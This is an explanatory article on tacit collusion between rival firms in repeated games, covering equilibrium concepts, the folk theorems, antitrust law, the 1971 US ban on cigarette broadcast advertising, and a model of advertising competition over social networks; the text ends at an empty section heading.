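# Tacit cooperation between competing firms in repeated games: when both gain from a switch to restraint, and when the switch holds

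## Competition in one round and over many rounds

Tacit cooperation between competing firms is mutual restraint that they reach and maintain without communicating or making an agreement. Economists usually call it tacit collusion. It occurs in markets with few sellers, such as two gas stations on one street or a handful of airlines on the same route, where each firm's profit depends heavily on what its rivals do. Firms in these markets often cut prices or pay for advertising that mostly cancels out, and all of them would earn more if they all eased off. But a firm that eases off alone loses business to the others. Economists use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to study whether firms can switch to mutual restraint and maintain it.

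### One round

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each week, without knowing what the other will do, each firm brings either 3 or 4 truckloads to market. The more they bring in total, the lower the price, so the profit on each truckload, in thousands of dollars, is 12 minus the total. If both firms bring 3, the profit per truckload is 12 − 6 = 6, and each firm earns 18. If both bring 4, the profit per truckload drops to 4 and each earns 16. If one brings 4 and the other 3, the profit per truckload is 5, so the first earns 20 and the second 15.

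| Profits (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2 restrained: 3 truckloads | Firm 2 aggressive: 4 truckloads |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 restrained: 3 truckloads** | 18, 18 (a, a) | 15, 20 (c, b) |
| **Firm 1 aggressive: 4 truckloads** | 20, 15 (b, c) | 16, 16 (d, d) |

The notation follows Harrington and Zhao (2012), *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*. Each firm earns a when both hold back and d when both are aggressive. When only one holds back, the aggressive firm earns b and the restrained one earns c. A game in which b > a > d ≥ c is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent.

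Each firm earns more by bringing 4 truckloads than by bringing 3, whether its rival brings 3 or 4. If the rival brings 3, bringing 4 earns 20 and bringing 3 earns 18. If the rival brings 4, bringing 4 earns 16 and bringing 3 earns 15. Both firms therefore bring 4. This is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions in a single round from which neither firm gains by changing its own action alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm could add a truckload and earn 20 instead of 18. Both firms bringing 4 is still an equilibrium when they can choose any quantity. Against a rival that brings 4, a firm that brings q earns q × (8 − q), which is highest when q is 4.

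Yet both firms prefer (a, a), where each gets 18, to (d, d), where each gets 16. Moving from (d, d) to (a, a) is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. If only one firm switches to restraint, the change is not a Pareto improvement, because that firm's payoff falls from 16 to 15.

A Pareto improvement for the firms can be bad overall, because it counts only the firms as players and leaves out their customers. When the firms cut back from 8 truckloads to 6, buyers pay $2,000 more for each truckload. Economists measure what buyers gain from a market as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. In this example that difference falls from $32,000 to $18,000, so buyers lose $14,000 while the two firms together gain $4,000.

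Restraint can be any action less aggressive than the one-shot Nash equilibrium, not only holding back output. The most familiar alternative is a higher price. Harrington and Zhao describe an extreme case of price competition, in which two firms sell identical goods at the same constant cost. If both charge the monopoly price, each earns a. A firm that slightly undercuts this price takes all the customers at almost the same profit per sale, so b is about twice a. If both price at cost, neither earns anything, and a firm that keeps its price high while its rival sells at cost also earns nothing, so c and d are both zero. The temptation to cheat and the reward for joint restraint are both much larger than in the truckload example.

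Advertising can produce the same ranking of profits. A firm that advertises heavily wins customers from a rival that advertises little. If both advertise heavily, each may end up with the customers it would have had anyway, minus the cost of its campaign. Unlike a truce over prices, a truce over advertising need not hurt buyers if the advertising did little except move them from one firm to the other.

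### Many rounds

Rival firms usually compete more than once. In a repeated game, the same players play the same one-round game again and again. In the standard version, each firm sees everything both firms did in earlier rounds. Only that knowledge carries over, so the profits in the table are the same in every round.

Repetition, however, gives each firm many more strategies. In a single round a strategy is just an action, 3 truckloads or 4. In a repeated game it is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of play, such as "bring 4 every week" or "bring 3 until the other firm brings 4, and bring 4 from then on". Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, puts the number of strategies in a prisoner's dilemma of only five rounds at more than two billion for each player. A rule that responds to the rival's past moves must cover one situation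 in the first round, two in the second, then four, eight and sixteen. That makes 31 situations with two possible actions in each, so there are 2 to the power of 31, or about 2.1 billion, such rules.

To compare strategies, a firm has to add up profits that arrive at different times. The usual method is discounting. The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next round's profit relative to this round's. Profit two rounds away gets the weight δ², profit three rounds away δ³, and so on. A steady profit of π per round, for ever, is then worth

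π + δπ + δ²π + … = π / (1 − δ).

With δ at 0.9, earning 18 every week is worth 180 today, and earning 16 every week is worth 160. Interest is one source of discounting, since money received now can earn a return. At an interest rate of r per round, δ is 1 / (1 + r). Rasmusen gives the extreme case of a real interest rate of 1,000 percent a year, which makes δ about 0.09. Next year's earnings then hardly matter, and the repeated game is almost the same as a single round.

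The discount factor can also represent the chance that the rivalry continues. This interpretation often suits business better, because few firms expect to face the same rival forever. Suppose that after each round there is a 10 percent chance that the rivalry ends, because a new product replaces the old one or somebody buys one of the firms. Next round's profit then counts for 0.9 of its face value because it may never come, and the sum is the same as before. When firms discount for both interest and the chance of ending, δ is the product of the two weights. A firm that weights next round's profit at 0.98 for interest, and sees a 95 percent chance of reaching that round, has a δ of about 0.93.

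Rasmusen points out that a game with a constant chance of ending works like an infinite one. If the chance of continuing after each round is 90 percent, the game lasts ten rounds on average. But however long the firms have already competed, they can expect as many more rounds as they did at the start, and no round is ever known to be the last. If the rivalry is certain to end by some fixed date, the game behaves like one of fixed length, even if nobody knows exactly when before that date it will end, because the time that could remain shrinks as the date approaches.

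### Threats worth believing

When strategies are rules for responding to past play, a firm can reward restraint and punish aggression. A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is a pair of rules such that neither firm gains by switching to another rule. This standard is too weak for most purposes because it allows a firm to be restrained by a threat that its rival would never want to carry out, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Game theorists therefore usually require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are best replies to each other after every possible history, including those that would never occur if both firms followed their rules.

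One subgame-perfect equilibrium is always available, and it involves no restraint at all. Suppose firm 2 brings 4 truckloads every week, whatever has happened. Nothing firm 1 does today can then affect what firm 2 does tomorrow, so firm 1 may as well maximize today's profit, and it does that by bringing 4. The same holds next week and after any history. The argument works for firm 2 as well, and it works for any δ, however patient the firms are. So repeating the one-shot Nash equilibrium in every round, the competitive baseline, is an equilibrium of every standard repeated game. (If this month's advertising built up a loyalty among customers that lasted into the next, the rounds would no longer be separate and the argument would need more care.)

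Restraint can be an equilibrium too. In Rasmusen's example, the Grim Strategy, a firm holds back until either firm is aggressive, and is then aggressive forever. The threat is believable because the punishment is the competitive baseline, so once it has begun, neither firm can gain by ending it alone. Whether the punishment is also harsh enough to deter cheating depends on δ.

Tit-for-Tat, a better-known rule, does worse by this standard. A firm that follows it starts with restraint and then copies its rival's previous move. Suppose both firms use it, and one week firm 1 brings 4 truckloads instead of 3. The next week firm 2 must bring 4, while firm 1 copies firm 2's earlier restraint and goes back to 3. The week after that, they swap. From then on each firm alternates between earning 20 and 15, an average of 17.5. If firm 2 had ignored the offense and kept bringing 3, both would have gone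 back to earning 18 the next week. Rasmusen concludes that, without discounting, Tit-for-Tat is almost never subgame perfect, because the injured firm would rather forgive.

Discounting does not make the threat to retaliate credible in this example. A firm that retaliates gets 20, then 15, then 20, the same as if it had cheated first. If it is patient enough to prefer a steady 18 to that sequence, it will not want to cheat, but it will not want to retaliate either.

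Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and the game is unlikely enough to end after any given round, almost any pattern of play over a finite stretch of rounds can occur in some subgame-perfect equilibrium. Both permanent restraint and permanent aggression qualify. Rasmusen concludes that it means almost nothing to say that a behavior arises in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. That seems right as a warning against using the theory to predict restraint. The theory is more useful for finding conditions under which restraint could not last.

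### Tacit and explicit cooperation

Two firms face the same arithmetic and the same temptations whether they agreed on 3 truckloads in conversation or reached that number by watching each other. Harrington and Zhao say explicit collusion involves express communication about what the firms will do and how they will hold each other to it, while tacit collusion is coordination without such communication. A common way to start tacit collusion is for one firm to raise its price in the hope that the others will follow.

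In *In Re High Fructose Corn Syrup Antitrust Litigation*, a case about price fixing among makers of a corn sweetener, the US federal appeals judge Richard Posner (2002) considered how the law might see such a hint. He observed that a firm that raises its price expecting rivals to follow could be seen as making "the offer of a unilateral contract", which the rivals accept by raising theirs. On that view tacit coordination would already be an agreement, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against price fixing, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. But Posner did not decide the case on that basis. He went on to note a general belief, which the plaintiffs shared, that they had to prove an express agreement with actual communication.

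Thirteen years later, the same judge wrote more bluntly in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*: "Express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not" (Posner, 2015). Four wireless carriers had raised the price of a single text message from as little as 2 cents to 20 cents, through ten increases in total, and Posner found no good evidence that they had agreed to do so. His main reason for not banning tacit collusion was that a seller has to charge some price, so a court enforcing a ban would have to decide how hard each firm must compete, much as a regulator sets the rates of a public utility. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow has still argued for a ban.

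Economists use "tacit cooperation" to mean cooperation without any agreement, spoken or unspoken. In law, "tacit" can also describe an unspoken agreement. Collusion that rests on a real agreement is unlawful even if the agreement is unspoken, such as a wink and a nod (Panner 2018). The FTC and DOJ (2024) used the word in this legal sense when they told a court that Section 1 covers tacit agreements as well as express ones.

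In the United States today, explicit price fixing is illegal in itself, but parallel pricing alone is not. Plaintiffs without direct proof of an agreement need "plus factors", such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm in a competitive market. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, found enough plus factors to revive a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that allegedly fed private data into one shared pricing program and followed its advice 90 percent of the time. European Union law also lets firms adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, but it forbids them to coordinate through direct or indirect contact, as Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's Guidance on Information Exchange* explains. Even contact that falls well short of a price agreement can be illegal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-298/22*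 (2024), which concerned 14 Portuguese banks, held that exchanging information could by itself amount to a restriction of competition.

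## Two meanings of "sustainable"

Researchers use "sustainable" to mean either that two rival firms both earn more under a truce than they would by competing, or that the truce lasts because neither firm wants to break it. A truce can have either property without the other.

### The two definitions

Varma, Lasaulce and colleagues (2020), in *Allocating marketing resources over social networks*, use the word to mean that a plan pays. They model two firms that run a series of advertising campaigns aimed at the same customers, and they propose that the firms compete for some campaigns and then both stop advertising. They call such a plan sustainable if, for each firm i,

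U_i(plan) ≥ U_i(one-shot Nash equilibrium in every campaign),

where U_i is firm i's average profit per campaign. In the truckload game, a plan to bring 3 truckloads each week meets this condition, because each firm earns 18 instead of 16. A plan that meets it leaves neither firm worse off than the competitive baseline would.

Because the condition uses ≥ rather than >, the competitive baseline itself qualifies, although it is not a Pareto improvement. The average also gives every campaign the same weight, so a firm that discounts future profits may prefer to compete even when restraint gives it a higher average. Suppose the two truckload firms take turns, one bringing 4 while the other brings 3. The firm that holds back first earns 15, then 20, then 15 again, for an average of 17.5, compared with 16 under competition. If its discount factor is 0.2, it values the first two weeks at 15 + 0.2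 × 20 = 19 and two weeks of competition at 16 + 0.2 × 16 = 19.2. Every later pair of weeks compares the same way, so this firm would rather compete.

Economists who study repeated games, by contrast, usually call a plan sustainable if it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Such a plan is self-enforcing because neither firm gains by departing from it, given how the rival will respond. To judge whether a plan is self-enforcing, one has to know what each firm would do after a departure, as well as the actions the firms intend to take.

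### Neither property implies the other

Suppose two firms can each bring 3 or 4 truckloads a week, and both are impatient, with a discount factor of 0.2, perhaps because the market will probably disappear within a week or two. If both bring 3 every week, each values its profits at 18 / (1 − 0.2) = 22.5, compared with 16 / (1 − 0.2) = 20 at the competitive baseline, so restraint is better for both. But a firm that brings 4 from the first week on earns 20 in that week and at least 16 in every later week, whatever its rival does, which is worth at least 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 24. No punishment can push the cheater below 24, and restraint yields only 22.5, so no plan for permanent restraint is self-enforcing.

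For the opposite case, let the firms choose any quantity and let δ be 0.9. Firm 1 brings 6 truckloads every week and firm 2 brings 3. The profit per truckload is 12 − 9 = 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9. If firm 1 brings any other quantity, both firms bring 4 from then on. If firm 2 departs from the plan, firm 1 keeps bringing 6.

Firm 2 has no reason to depart from the plan. Against 6 truckloads, a firm that brings q earns q × (6 − q), which is highest when q is 3, and nothing firm 2 does will change firm 1's later behavior. Firm 1 could earn 20.25 in one week by cutting back to 4.5 truckloads, but it would then earn 16 every week after that. Cheating is worth 20.25 + 0.9 × 160 = 164.25, and following the plan is worth 180. So the plan is self-enforcing, although firm 2 earns 9 a week instead of the 16 it would earn in the competitive baseline. Economists call this division of the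 market the Stackelberg outcome, after a model in which one firm commits to a large quantity and the other chooses its best response.

### Why a gain for both firms is not enough

Varma and colleagues chose the word "sustainable" because they thought firms would accept a plan that paid each of them more than pure competition would. That view depends on three premises.

One assumption is that the firms would otherwise play the competitive baseline. They might not, since it is only one of many equilibria in a repeated game. Suppose the firms in the truckload example have already gradually cut output to 3.5 truckloads each and earn 17.5. A plan that paid 17 would beat the baseline of 16, but both firms would turn it down. If they were in a price war, both might welcome a plan that paid 15.

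The baseline is even shakier in the advertising model, where customers' leanings carry over from one campaign to the next. A firm that plays the one-shot Nash equilibrium considers only what its advertising earns in the current campaign, not how it affects the customers the firm will start with in the next. A firm that looked further ahead might well spend a different amount, so repeating the one-shot equilibrium may not be an equilibrium of the whole series. Varma and colleagues leave that question open, and describe finding strategies that are both Pareto-optimal and in equilibrium as a much harder problem.

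The argument also assumes that a firm that accepts the switch has to keep to it. If the firms could sign an enforceable contract, a gain for both would be nearly enough to show that the switch would hold. But a contract between competitors to raise prices is illegal in the United States, and firms that cooperate tacitly have no contract.

If acceptance does not bind the firms, the argument needs its remaining premise, that neither firm does better by accepting and then cheating. The definition does not establish this, because it compares only two paths that both firms follow. A truckload firm that expects its rival to hold back this week chooses between 18 if it also holds back and 20 if it cheats, not between 18 and 16. Only what happens in later weeks can give it a reason to hold back, and that depends on the threats behind the plan.

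Even if all three premises hold, the firms may disagree about which plan to accept. If firm 1 brings 3.3 truckloads and firm 2 brings 2.7, the profit per truckload is still 6, so they earn 19.8 and 16.2. Both firms also earn more than the baseline under this plan, and firm 1 will prefer it to an even split.

The argument remains useful only as a test for arrangements that somebody else enforces. A firm that would lose from such an arrangement has a reason to oppose it, but if both firms would gain, they may well lobby for it together.

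### How little can a firm earn in equilibrium?

The condition of Varma and colleagues requires each firm to earn at least its one-shot Nash payoff. Equilibrium has a different lower bound, the minmax payoff, which is the lowest profit to which a rival can hold a firm that knows what the rival is doing and responds as well as it can. Formally, it is the firm's profit maximized over its own actions, then minimized over the rival's. No equilibrium, repeated or not, can give a firm less on average, because the firm could do better by responding as well as it can in every round.

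Whether the two floors differ depends on what the firms can do to each other.

| Form of competition | One-shot Nash payoff | Minmax payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 truckloads | 16 | 16 |
| Any number of truckloads | 16 | 0 |
| Prices, with identical goods and costs | 0 | 0 |

With only two quantities to choose from, a firm hurts its rival most by bringing 4 truckloads, which it already does in the one-shot equilibrium. The same holds in every prisoner's dilemma, so any self-enforcing plan in such a game gives each firm at least its competitive baseline. That is why the Stackelberg example needed a wider choice of quantities. When firms can bring as much as they like, one can flood the market with 12 truckloads, and the other then does best to stay home and earn nothing. In the advertising model, too, a firm can hurt its rival more than it does in the one-shot equilibrium if it has money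 left to spend.

The folk theorems describe what patient firms can sustain above each floor. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) covers the higher floor. If a pattern of play gives every player more than a one-shot Nash equilibrium does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. They do so through the threat of Nash reversion, a permanent return to that one-shot equilibrium after any cheating.

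This theorem is the strongest link between the two meanings of "sustainable". If both firms strictly gain from steady restraint, are patient enough, and threaten to go back to competing, restraint is self-enforcing as long as the rivalry has no known end. The theorem covers the standard repeated game, in which only knowledge carries over between rounds, so it does not apply directly to the model of Varma and colleagues.

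In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result down to the lower floor, the minmax level. Game theorists already knew that players could sustain almost any payoffs above that level by threatening to hold a cheater to it forever. But the threat wasn't credible, because a firm that flooded a market forever would ruin itself. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both punish each other for a limited number of rounds after any cheating, then return to the original plan. If either player shirks during the punishment, the punishment starts again.

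The truckload firms can use this device to sustain an outcome that is worse for both than the competitive baseline. Suppose δ is 0.95 and each firm brings 5 truckloads every week, earning 10 instead of the baseline 16. If either firm departs from 5, both bring 12 truckloads the next week and lose 12 on each, or 144 apiece. Then they return to 5.

Following the plan is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200. At the start of a punishment week, taking part is worth −144 + 0.95 × 200 = 46. A firm that stays home loses nothing that week but faces the same punishment a week later, so staying home is worth 0.95 × 46 = 43.7. Both firms therefore take part. In an ordinary week, the best a firm can do by cheating is to bring 3.5 truckloads and earn 12.25. Because punishment follows, cheating is worth 12.25 + 43.7, or about 56, far less than 200. The plan is therefore self-enforcing, even though it pays each firm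 10 a week and they would earn 16 without it. Nash reversion could not support the plan, because a return to 16 a week would reward a firm for cheating.

With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition, because the players who carry out a punishment may have to be rewarded separately. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players always receive the same payoff, so none can punish another without suffering equally. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium in that game gives each player an average payoff of at least 1/4, although the minmax payoff is 0.

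Friedman's theorem covers plans that both firms prefer to the baseline, while Fudenberg and Maskin's also covers plans that leave one or both worse off than at the baseline. Proving that a plan is self-enforcing therefore doesn't show that both firms prefer it to the baseline.

### The ban on cigarette commercials

A government can make restraint binding. In April 1970 the US Congress banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from January 2, 1971. After that date no cigarette maker could go back on the air, whatever it stood to gain, so for broadcast advertising the only open question was whether the firms earned more than before.

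The cigarette industry looked like a good candidate for tacit cooperation. Six firms held more than 99 percent of the market and competed mostly through advertising, according to the political scientist Doron in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*. A Philip Morris executive said in 1971 that the main purpose of television advertising was to get smokers to switch brands. Tobacco executives had an interest in saying so, but *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) supports the claim with an estimate that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban.

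The firms seem to have expected a gain. A brokerage house calculated in 1968 that a ban in force that year would have raised earnings per share by about 25 percent at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60 percent at two smaller firms. In July 1969 an industry leader, Joseph Cullman, told the Senate that the companies would stop advertising on the air by September 1970. According to Doron, Cullman's one condition was a waiver from the antitrust laws, because a joint withdrawal might count as collusion.

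The companies' advertising spending fell at first, from about $315 million in 1970, 69 percent of it on television and radio, to $252 million in 1971. But their spending on newspapers and magazines more than doubled over the same period, from $64 million to $158 million. By a broader measure that includes promotions, they spent $361 million in 1970 and $491 million in 1975, before adjusting for inflation. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, points out that simple static models cannot account for this rebound, and explains it with a model in which firms compete over time. Congress had banned advertising only on television and radio, so each firm kept trying to win its rivals' customers in print.

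Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, conclude that the companies gained financially from the ban on broadcast advertising. They compared the industry's mix of inputs in each year from 1963 to 2002 with the cheapest mix that, judging from the whole record, would have supported the same sales. The average score for misallocated marketing, where zero means none, fell from 0.24 before the ban to 0.02 in the years 1971 to 1986. They take this to suggest that the firms had been in a prisoner's dilemma over broadcast advertising. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. It concerns costs, and if sales held up after 1971 for some other reason, the earlier commercials would look more wasteful than they were.

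Studies of profits and share prices disagree. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the ban reduced competition, and Iwasaki and Tremblay report that Eckard also found a significant rise in profits. But Bihari and Seldon (2006), in *The Effect of Government Advertising Policies on the Market Power*, estimated that the ban decreased the firms' market power.

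Economists have also run event studies, which look for unusual movements in share prices when investors learn of a new policy. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) concluded that the ban had helped the industry, but Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin's *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (1999) found no such benefit. Wooster and Gallet's *Settling the Smoke* (2005) estimated that antismoking policies between 1964 and 1971 cost the industry about $1.5 billion. That total covers 23 regulatory events, so it does not isolate the ban's effect.

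Any gain in profits would also be hard to credit to the truce, because it may have come more from the end of antismoking messages on the air. According to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, federal rules from 1968 through 1970 required stations to carry one antismoking message for every four cigarette commercials. Doron values the free airtime at about $50 million a year. Once the commercials stopped, stations no longer had to run the messages. Smoking per person had fallen by 2.6 percent a year while the messages ran, and total cigarette sales then rose by about 2.5 percent a year for five years.

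There is good evidence that the ban temporarily saved the firms money on advertising, but only weak evidence that it made them more profitable in the long run, even though they did not have to trust each other to stay off the air.

### Customers and others outside the comparison

Both meanings of "sustainable" concern only the firms. When firms avoid price cuts or limit output, their customers usually lose, and often lose more than the firms gain, as happens when the truckload firms cut back from 4 truckloads each to 3. In the perverse equilibrium with 5 truckloads each, buyers gain $18,000 compared with the competitive baseline, and the firms together lose $12,000.

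Less advertising hurts customers who learned about products or prices from it, but may help those it merely persuaded to pay more for a familiar name. Tremblay and Tremblay (1995), in *The Impact of Cigarette Advertising on Consumer Surplus, Profit, and Social Welfare*, estimated that cigarette advertising increased the firms' market power. It left smokers worse off as buyers, whether it was assumed to be purely persuasive or purely informative. Those estimates imply that a truce over advertising would help customers, but Eckard's finding that the ban weakened competition suggests the opposite.

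Motta argues that a ban is more likely to lower prices in mature industries, where products would seem much alike without advertising and where advertising mainly lets firms charge more. Cigarettes seem to fit that description. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) reports that demand became more sensitive to price after 1971, which gave firms a reason to charge less. But smokers also stuck more closely to their usual brands, which made a price cut less likely to win them over.

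In *The Effects of Sin Taxes and Advertising Restrictions in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, a study of sugar-sweetened drinks, Abi Rafeh, Dubois and colleagues (2026) found that restricting advertising had a significantly weaker effect when the drinks were already taxed.

A gain to buyers is a doubtful measure of benefit when the product is cigarettes. A lower price counts as a gain to smokers, but it may also lead them to smoke more, and the usual calculation leaves out the harm to the people around them. Broadcasters lost too, since cigarette makers had bought $217 million of airtime in 1970. Companies that hoped to enter the market also lost because, as Doron notes, a new brand would have great difficulty establishing itself without national advertising.

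## A plan to compete first and then stop advertising

The 1971 ban ended broadcast advertising by all cigarette makers on the same day, whatever their market positions. Rivals that give up advertising voluntarily can choose when to stop, and a firm that is behind will want to catch up first. Varma and colleagues' plan allows for this by having the firms play the one-shot Nash equilibrium for the first K1 campaigns and only then stop advertising. The competition moves their market shares toward a level that depends only on what advertising costs each firm. Once the shares are close enough to that level, both firms earn more by stopping.

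### How a campaign moves consumers

The market consists of N consumers who influence each other. Each has a leaning x between 0 and 1, which can be read as the chance that the consumer buys from Firm 1 rather than Firm 2. If the firms aim a1 and a2 units of advertising at a consumer, the leaning becomes

(x + a1) / (1 + a1 + a2).

If a consumer's leaning starts at 0.5 and only Firm 1 spends a unit on advertising, the leaning rises to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If Firm 2 also spends a unit, the leaning is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, so both firms have paid without changing it.

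The rule comes from an earlier model of a single campaign in *Marketing resource allocation in duopolies over social networks* by Varma, Morărescu and colleagues (2018). They interpret the rule as a consumer updating the odds of choosing each product. They also point out that it behaves sensibly at the extremes. A tiny amount of advertising has little effect on consumers, and when both firms spend very large amounts, only the ratio of their spending matters.

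Economists use the same formula for contests in which some contestants have a head start. Each contestant's chance of winning is its head start plus its effort, divided by the sum of all contestants' head starts and efforts. In the advertising model, the head starts are x for Firm 1 and 1 − x for Firm 2. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) derives the formula from three conditions: more effort must improve a contestant's chances, the relative chances within any subgroup must be the same as if only that subgroup competed, and shifting effort from one contestant to another must not affect anyone else's chances. The proof needs at least three contestants, so it makes the formula more natural but doesn't strictly justify it for two firms.

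Between campaigns, consumers influence each other by talking. Each consumer's leaning changes at a rate equal to the sum, over everyone they listen to, of the weight of the link times the gap between the two leanings. Without advertising, a connected group drifts toward a common view.

Talk makes some consumers worth more than others. A consumer's value, ρ (rho), is the revenue across the whole network that depends on that consumer's leaning just after a campaign. Suppose Ben listens to Ana with weight 1 and Ana listens to nobody. One unit of time later, Ben's leaning is 63 percent Ana's and 37 percent his own. If revenue depends on leanings at that moment, Ana's ρ is 1.63 and Ben's is 0.37. The values add up to 2, the number of consumers, because talk only averages leanings. In a 15-person network from the one-campaign paper, ρ runs from 0.27 to 2.30 and adds up to 15. Revenue can also be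 totaled over the period after a campaign, which changes the values of ρ but nothing else in the formulas.

If y is a consumer's leaning just after the campaign, the firms' profits from that consumer are

Firm 1: ρy − λ1a1

Firm 2: ρ(1 − y) − λ2a2,

where λ1 and λ2 (lambda) are the costs of a unit of advertising. A firm's profit from the campaign is the sum over all consumers.

The two firms' revenues always add up to ρ, however much they advertise. Advertising in this model only moves customers from one firm to the other, much as the evidence suggests it did for cigarettes. Any advertising therefore lowers the firms' joint profit, which is highest when neither advertises. Whether both firms gain from stopping depends only on how the market is then divided between them. In a young market, where advertising brings in new buyers, stopping would be less attractive than the model implies.

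### What the firms spend in one campaign

Each firm has a budget, but suppose that it is large enough not to matter. The firms can then treat each consumer separately. Write S for 1 + a1 + a2. A small increase in Firm 1's advertising raises the leaning y at a rate of (1 − y)/S, and a small increase in Firm 2's lowers it at a rate of y/S. Each firm adds advertising until the last bit brings in exactly what it costs, so if both advertise,

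ρ(1 − y)/S = λ1 and ρy/S = λ2.

Adding the two equations gives S = ρ/(λ1 + λ2). Putting that back into the second gives

y = λ2/(λ1 + λ2),

which Varma and colleagues call η (eta). The amounts of advertising follow from the rule for leanings:

a1 = ηS − x and a2 = (1 − η)S − (1 − x).

A firm's head start replaces its own advertising one for one. If a consumer already leans toward Firm 1 by an extra 0.1, Firm 1 buys 0.1 fewer units of advertising, Firm 2 buys 0.1 more, and the consumer still ends up at η. The firm with cheaper advertising gets the larger share. If λ1 is 1 and λ2 is 0.5, η is 1/3, so Firm 2 gets two thirds of the consumer's business.

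These formulas hold only when both amounts are positive. If a consumer leans strongly enough toward Firm 1, only Firm 2 advertises. With the same costs and a ρ of 3, this happens when the leaning is above 2/3. If the leaning starts at 0.8, Firm 2 buys about 1.19 units and lowers it to 0.37. Both firms advertise in the next campaign, and the leaning falls to 1/3.

The firms never both advertise to a consumer whose ρ is at most λ1 + λ2. With a ρ of 1.2 and the same costs, neither firm gains from advertising when the consumer's leaning is between 0.17 and 0.42. If the leaning starts at 0.6, only Firm 2 advertises, lowering it to 0.5, then 0.46, and gradually to 0.42. Competition then dies down by itself, leaving no advertising for the firms to agree to stop.

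### Where the shares settle

In a network, firms compete for the influential consumers and often don't advertise to the rest, who follow the influential ones. For example, with costs of 1 and 0.5, both firms would advertise to Ana if her leaning were near 1/3, but neither would advertise to Ben if he had the same leaning.

Varma and colleagues prove that if the firms keep playing the one-shot equilibrium, every consumer's leaning nevertheless converges to the same value, η. They assume that influence can travel, directly or through others, from any consumer to any other, and that in every campaign the most influential consumer's ρ exceeds λ1 + λ2.

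The proof tracks the largest distance between any consumer's leaning and η. Advertising never moves a leaning away from η. When consumers talk, each leaning becomes an average of several, which can't be farther from η than the farthest of them. In a connected network, the average is strictly closer unless everyone already agrees. If everyone agrees on a value other than η, the firms' advertising to the most influential consumer breaks the agreement and the process continues. So the largest distance keeps shrinking until all the leanings are at η.

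If no consumer's ρ exceeds λ1 + λ2, the network can settle at any common leaning within a range, and the firms don't advertise there.

Varma and colleagues argue for stopping because the return on advertising becomes negligible once shares have settled. That is true for the two firms together but not for either one alone. With a single consumer at 1/3, a ρ of 3 and costs of 1 and 0.5, Firm 1 buys 1/3 of a unit of advertising and earns 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If it stopped while Firm 2 carried on, the consumer's leaning would fall to 0.2 and Firm 1 would earn only 0.6. Each firm needs to keep advertising to hold its share for as long as the other advertises.

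### How much silence saves

A single consumer is the easiest case to follow, because a consumer with nobody to talk to keeps the same leaning when advertising stops. For this consumer, ρ is the length of time between campaigns. Suppose this is three months, with one unit of revenue a month, and the costs are again 1 and 0.5.

At a leaning of 1/3, Firm 1 buys 1/3 of a unit of advertising at a cost of 1 per unit, and Firm 2 buys 2/3 of a unit at a cost of 0.5 per unit. Each firm spends 1/3, and the leaning after the campaign is still (1/3 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/3 + 2/3) = 1/3. Firm 1 earns 2/3 and Firm 2 earns 5/3. If neither advertised, they would earn 1 and 2.

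Both firms waste the same amount, and this is no coincidence. At x = η, Firm 1 buys η(S − 1) units and Firm 2 buys (1 − η)(S − 1). Multiplying by λ1 and λ2 gives the same expression for each firm's wasted spending:

W = [λ1λ2/(λ1 + λ2)] × [ρ/(λ1 + λ2) − 1].

The firm with cheaper advertising buys enough more of it that both firms spend the same amount. Halving both costs, to 0.5 and 0.25, would raise each firm's waste from 1/3 to 1/2 per campaign, because both would buy so much more advertising.

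Suppose the firms stop advertising when the leaning is x, which need not equal η. Firm 1 then earns ρx in every round. If the firms kept competing, it would soon earn ρη − W per round, so over a long horizon it prefers that they stop if x is above η − W/ρ. Firm 2 earns ρ(1 − x) if they stop and would soon earn ρ(1 − η) − W if they kept competing, so it prefers that they stop if x is below η + W/ρ. Both gain only if x is within W/ρ of η. In the example, W/ρ is 1/9, so x has to be between 0.22 and 0.44.

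The range is slightly wider when few campaigns remain. The firm that is behind has to spend extra in its first competitive campaign to catch up, and this expense matters more when fewer campaigns follow. In the example, the range is 0.21 to 0.45 with five campaigns left.

It also widens as the consumer becomes more valuable, but only up to a point. W/ρ can be rewritten as

η(1 − η) − [λ1λ2/(λ1 + λ2)]/ρ,

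so it never reaches η(1 − η), however large ρ is. When the two costs are equal, η(1 − η) is 1/4. Two equally efficient advertisers therefore cannot both gain in the long run from freezing a market in which one of them has more than three quarters of the custom, even if they are spending a fortune on it.

### What the competition phase does

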